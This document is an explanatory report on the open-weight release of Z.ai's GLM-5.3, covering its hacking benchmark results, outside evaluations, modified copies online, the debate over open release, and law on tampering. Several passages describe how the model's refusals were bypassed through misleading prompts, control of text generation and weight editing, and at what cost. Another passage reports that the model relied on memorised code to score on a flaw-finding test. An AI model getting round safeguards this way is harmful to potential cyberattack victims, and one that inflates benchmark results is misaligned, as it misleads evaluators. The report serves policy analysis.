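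The test was demanding in that few attackers could match OpenAI's training methods and equipment. OpenAI also compared its tampered model with unmodified versions of other open models, so it probably overestimated what gpt-oss would add. But the company set the "High" level itself, and a better training method discovered later could get more out of the same weights. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

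### Why Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3

Z.ai, known in China as Zhipu AI, announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company had deliberately trained the model to find security flaws and wanted the time to test and strengthen its controls. Meanwhile, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments.

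Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, says that the model's cyber ability "developed faster than we expected" as the company increased the amount of later training. Cornelißen (2026) compares Z.ai's scores for the new model and its predecessor. The score rose from 77.2% to 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find flaws, and more than doubled, from 24.4% to 54.4%, on ExploitBench, which tests whether it can build attacks. The journalists Baptista and Chen reported Z.ai's figure of 78.0% for Anthropic's Mythos 5 on ExploitBench.

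All of this improvement came from further training on the base model that GLM-5.2 also uses, and GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June. In principle, anyone with enough computing power and skill could have trained GLM-5.2 in the same way. A pre-release test that fine-tuned GLM-5.2 on a small budget would have missed this potential for improvement, so developers of the largest models should also consider attackers who can afford long training runs.

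Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified the model once the weights were public. The two weeks could therefore improve the safeguards only for people who left them in place. The two weeks also gave partners time to find flaws in other software before attackers had the same tool, but that isn't long for such work. If software makers fixed 5% of their remaining serious flaws each week, they would fix about 10% in two weeks and 64% in twenty.

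Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software in the about five months before a comparable open model was public. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious.

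### What outside testers found

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. It called GLM-5.3 "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date" but placed it about four months behind the best US models. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 61.1% on ExploitBench in CAISI's assessment, compared with 100% for the best US model, and 9.4% on the harder ExploitGym, compared with 44.4%.

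Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic published theirs on 29 September. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and doesn't release its own weights, so it has a commercial interest in showing that open models are dangerous. In its tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (13.7%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

CAISI and Anthropic scored GLM-5.3 differently and compared it with different models, which may explain why their assessments seem to disagree about how far behind it is. CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task and gave partial credit, while Anthropic counted only complete attacks. CAISI compared GLM-5.3 with the best US models of September. Anthropic compared it with a model it had announced about four months before GLM-5.3, which is the same gap that CAISI estimated.

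Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's refusals in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. According to Vonk, a misleading prompt worked in 64% of 50 trials, a technique that requires control over how the model generates text worked in 92%, and removing the refusals from the weights worked every time. None of these succeeded against Claude with its safeguards on, but Claude's programming interface doesn't allow the last two. The results for those two therefore reflect the difference between a hosted and an open-weight model more than the quality of Z.ai's refusal training.

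Anthropic spent about $4,400 on computing to remove GLM-5.3's refusals, and estimates that an experienced team could do it for about $1,200. The edited model refused 2% to 12% of clearly harmful requests, down from more than 90%, and did no worse on science questions. Running the model is a bigger obstacle because it needs data-centre hardware, but an attacker can rent that.

Vonk notes that Anthropic described the model as released "without meaningful safeguards" and that Anthropic didn't mention Z.ai's two weeks of extra work. Both accounts can be true if the work produced refusals that were easy to remove.

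For some tasks, an attacker may not need to remove a model's safeguards because the model may already comply. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the security company Irregular gave the official, unmodified GLM-5.3 thirteen simulated attacks to carry out. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

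In a separate test of finding flaws planted in open-source code, Irregular found that the model had drawn on code memorised from training in about 80% of the successful runs the company examined. High scores on such a test may overstate how well a model would do on private software, where it couldn't find flaws by comparing the code with a memorised version. Closed models also draw on memorised code, so the problem affects comparisons with older or less familiar code more than comparisons between leading models.

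### Altered copies in circulation

Modified versions of GLM-5.3 appeared online within days of its release, joining a large collection of such models. The AI policy publication Transformer reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models that could be used for cyber attacks* (2026) that in July 2026 Hugging Face, the main site for downloading open-weight models, hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having their safeguards removed. Transformer also found that the site enforced its rules unevenly.

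The figure is a count of labels, so it measures the danger poorly. A tampered copy of a small, outdated model counts as much as a tampered model that can write working attacks, and several uploads may be the same model in different file formats. The count also leaves out altered models that were never labelled or never shared. Gomes cites more than two million public models on the site in 2025, so the labelled ones made up at most about 0.3%.

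### The dispute over open release

People who would restrict release point out that nobody supervises a downloaded model. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that criminals with a private model could direct teams of hacking agents through every stage of a break-in, with no provider to notice. Zhang adds that a defender has to guard every way in, while an attacker needs only one, and cites early polling in which experts leaned towards thinking that AI would favour attackers in the short term. After the GLM-5.3 announcement, Greg Brockman, president of Z.ai's competitor OpenAI, warned that open models with leading cyber skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

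Supporters of openness reply that defenders need these models too. Tse and colleagues point out that defenders can adapt an open model and run it on their own machines, which lets them respond faster and depend less on a few companies. In 2026, for example, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach that involved OpenAI's models, because safeguards stopped leading US models from helping. Fasano and colleagues also grant that GLM-5.3 can help defenders.

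Releasing weights also spreads power more widely. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites research that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the graphics processors needed for AI. Countries without these processors can't train large models, but they can adapt somebody else's. He argues that restrictions would push users in these countries towards unofficial channels with less oversight.

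This is a strong argument for small and medium-sized models, which run on ordinary servers. It is weaker for a model like GLM-5.3, because a country without suitable hardware can't run it either. A policy could leave most open models alone and restrict only the few near the frontier in a dangerous field. Tse and colleagues limit their framework to such models for the same reason.

One developer withholding its weights delays the open release of similar capabilities only for a limited time, because AISI found that open models lag closed ones by a few months. Reassuring results can also go out of date quickly. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article that favours open release, suggested that the alarm might exceed the threat, because in July Kimi K3 hadn't achieved the most serious outcome on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. Within about two months, Anthropic reported that GLM-5.3 had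 carried out 50 complete attacks on that benchmark.

### Whether attacks have followed

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, found on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model, more than a month after its weights were released (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models.

His observation is relevant because warnings about specific dangers should eventually match what happens. But 39 days is a short time for someone to plan and carry out an attack, for the victim to discover it and for investigators to publish their findings. Investigators also can't ask a provider for records when the attacker ran the model privately. If they could identify the model in only 5% of serious attacks, the probability that none of ten attacks would be publicly attributed to it would be $0.95^{10}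 \approx 60\%$.

CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC said attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to models. On 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

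As reported, neither warning links the attacks to tampered models or names GLM-5.3. The NCSC mentions open models, which counts against the view that they have made no difference. But it also mentions resold access, which doesn't involve changing any weights, and it describes the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent versions of familiar ones. The rise began soon after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, but other models and tools also improved during those months, so the timing is weak evidence about the cause. Lambert's statement is about serious attacks attributed to one model, while the NCSC's is about attacks in general, so both can be correct.

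### Removing copies and enforcing licences

A hosting site can delete a tampered model, but people who have already downloaded it keep their copies and can upload them elsewhere. Deletion still makes the model harder to find for someone with little skill, who is also less able to remove the refusals without help, but it does little against an organised group.

Sites can't rely on labels, since uploaders would stop using them. A short test of whether copies of the most capable models refuse harmful requests would be harder to avoid. Deleting every model that fails would also hinder safety researchers, who use such models to generate test attacks, as Franco did when testing Anthropic's models. A site could instead require an account check before anyone downloads the most capable ones.

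Licences can forbid dangerous uses or the removal of safeguards. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which permits almost any change, but chose a different licence for GLM-5.3. Criminals will ignore a licence, but it binds companies that a developer can find and sue, and it gives hosting sites a clear reason to take a copy down.

Since the largest models need data-centre hardware, companies that rent out this hardware could check who their customers are and ban those who use tampered models for crime. To enforce a ban, they would need some knowledge of what customers run, which confidential computing hides from them. Gomes proposes chips that would record training runs and limit the computing available to unrecorded ones. He acknowledges that older chips lack these features and that monitoring raises civil liberties concerns. Removing a model's refusals also takes so little computing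 that it might fall below any practical limit.

The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, calls for tools to trace where harmful models came from. Such tools could help a site find renamed, altered copies of a known model, or help investigators connect an attack to a particular release.

### What the law asks about tampering

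The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Developers of such models must carry out adversarial testing and reduce the risks they find, even if they publish the weights. Companies that sign the Act's voluntary code of practice also agree to safeguards robust enough to withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, taking into account how they release the model. Read strictly, this commitment would be difficult for any open-weight model to meet with refusal training alone.

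The exemption for small modifications in the European Commission's guidelines covers most tampering. Somebody who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the change used more than a third of the original training computation. For a model trained with $10^{25}$ operations, that is about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per parameter per token, so fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 30 million tokens takes

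$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times (3 \times 10^{7}) \approx 1.3 \times 10^{19}$$

operations. This is more than 250,000 times below the limit, even though such a run could remove every refusal. The limit works as a measure of how much somebody has contributed to a model's abilities, but it doesn't detect changes to its safety.

Liability law may cover part of this gap. Gomes points to the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, under which companies that deploy a modified model can be liable for the harm it causes. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so it may not apply to a hobbyist who uploads a tampered model for free. An anonymous uploader would also be hard to sue.

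California's SB 53 requires leading developers to publish how they manage serious risks. Zhang observes that governments have so far mostly demanded this kind of transparency and have not prescribed particular technical measures. Axios reported in August 2026 that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models.

### Preparing for models nobody can recall

A column published by Lawfare, a website on law and national security, argues that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should concentrate on securing their own and private companies' systems. The NCSC's experience partly supports this, since the agency said good security practice would have prevented nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen. But many organisations don't follow good practice, and those that can't update their equipment quickly, such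 as hospitals and water companies, would benefit most from any delay in a model's release. Improving security is therefore compatible with restricting the most dangerous models.

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues likewise say that prevention alone can't be relied on once weights are public. For cyberattacks, they recommend building AI tools that help defenders more than attackers, fixing vulnerabilities faster and sharing reports of serious incidents. If investigators recorded which model an attacker had used, where they could find out, those reports would also help settle the argument between Lambert and his opponents.

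One recommended safeguard against biological weapons is to screen orders for synthetic DNA. A tampered model might tell someone what to order, but that person would still have to get the order past a supplier, and changing the model's weights doesn't affect the supplier's checks. Screening works only if nearly all suppliers take part, because a buyer turned down by one can try another.
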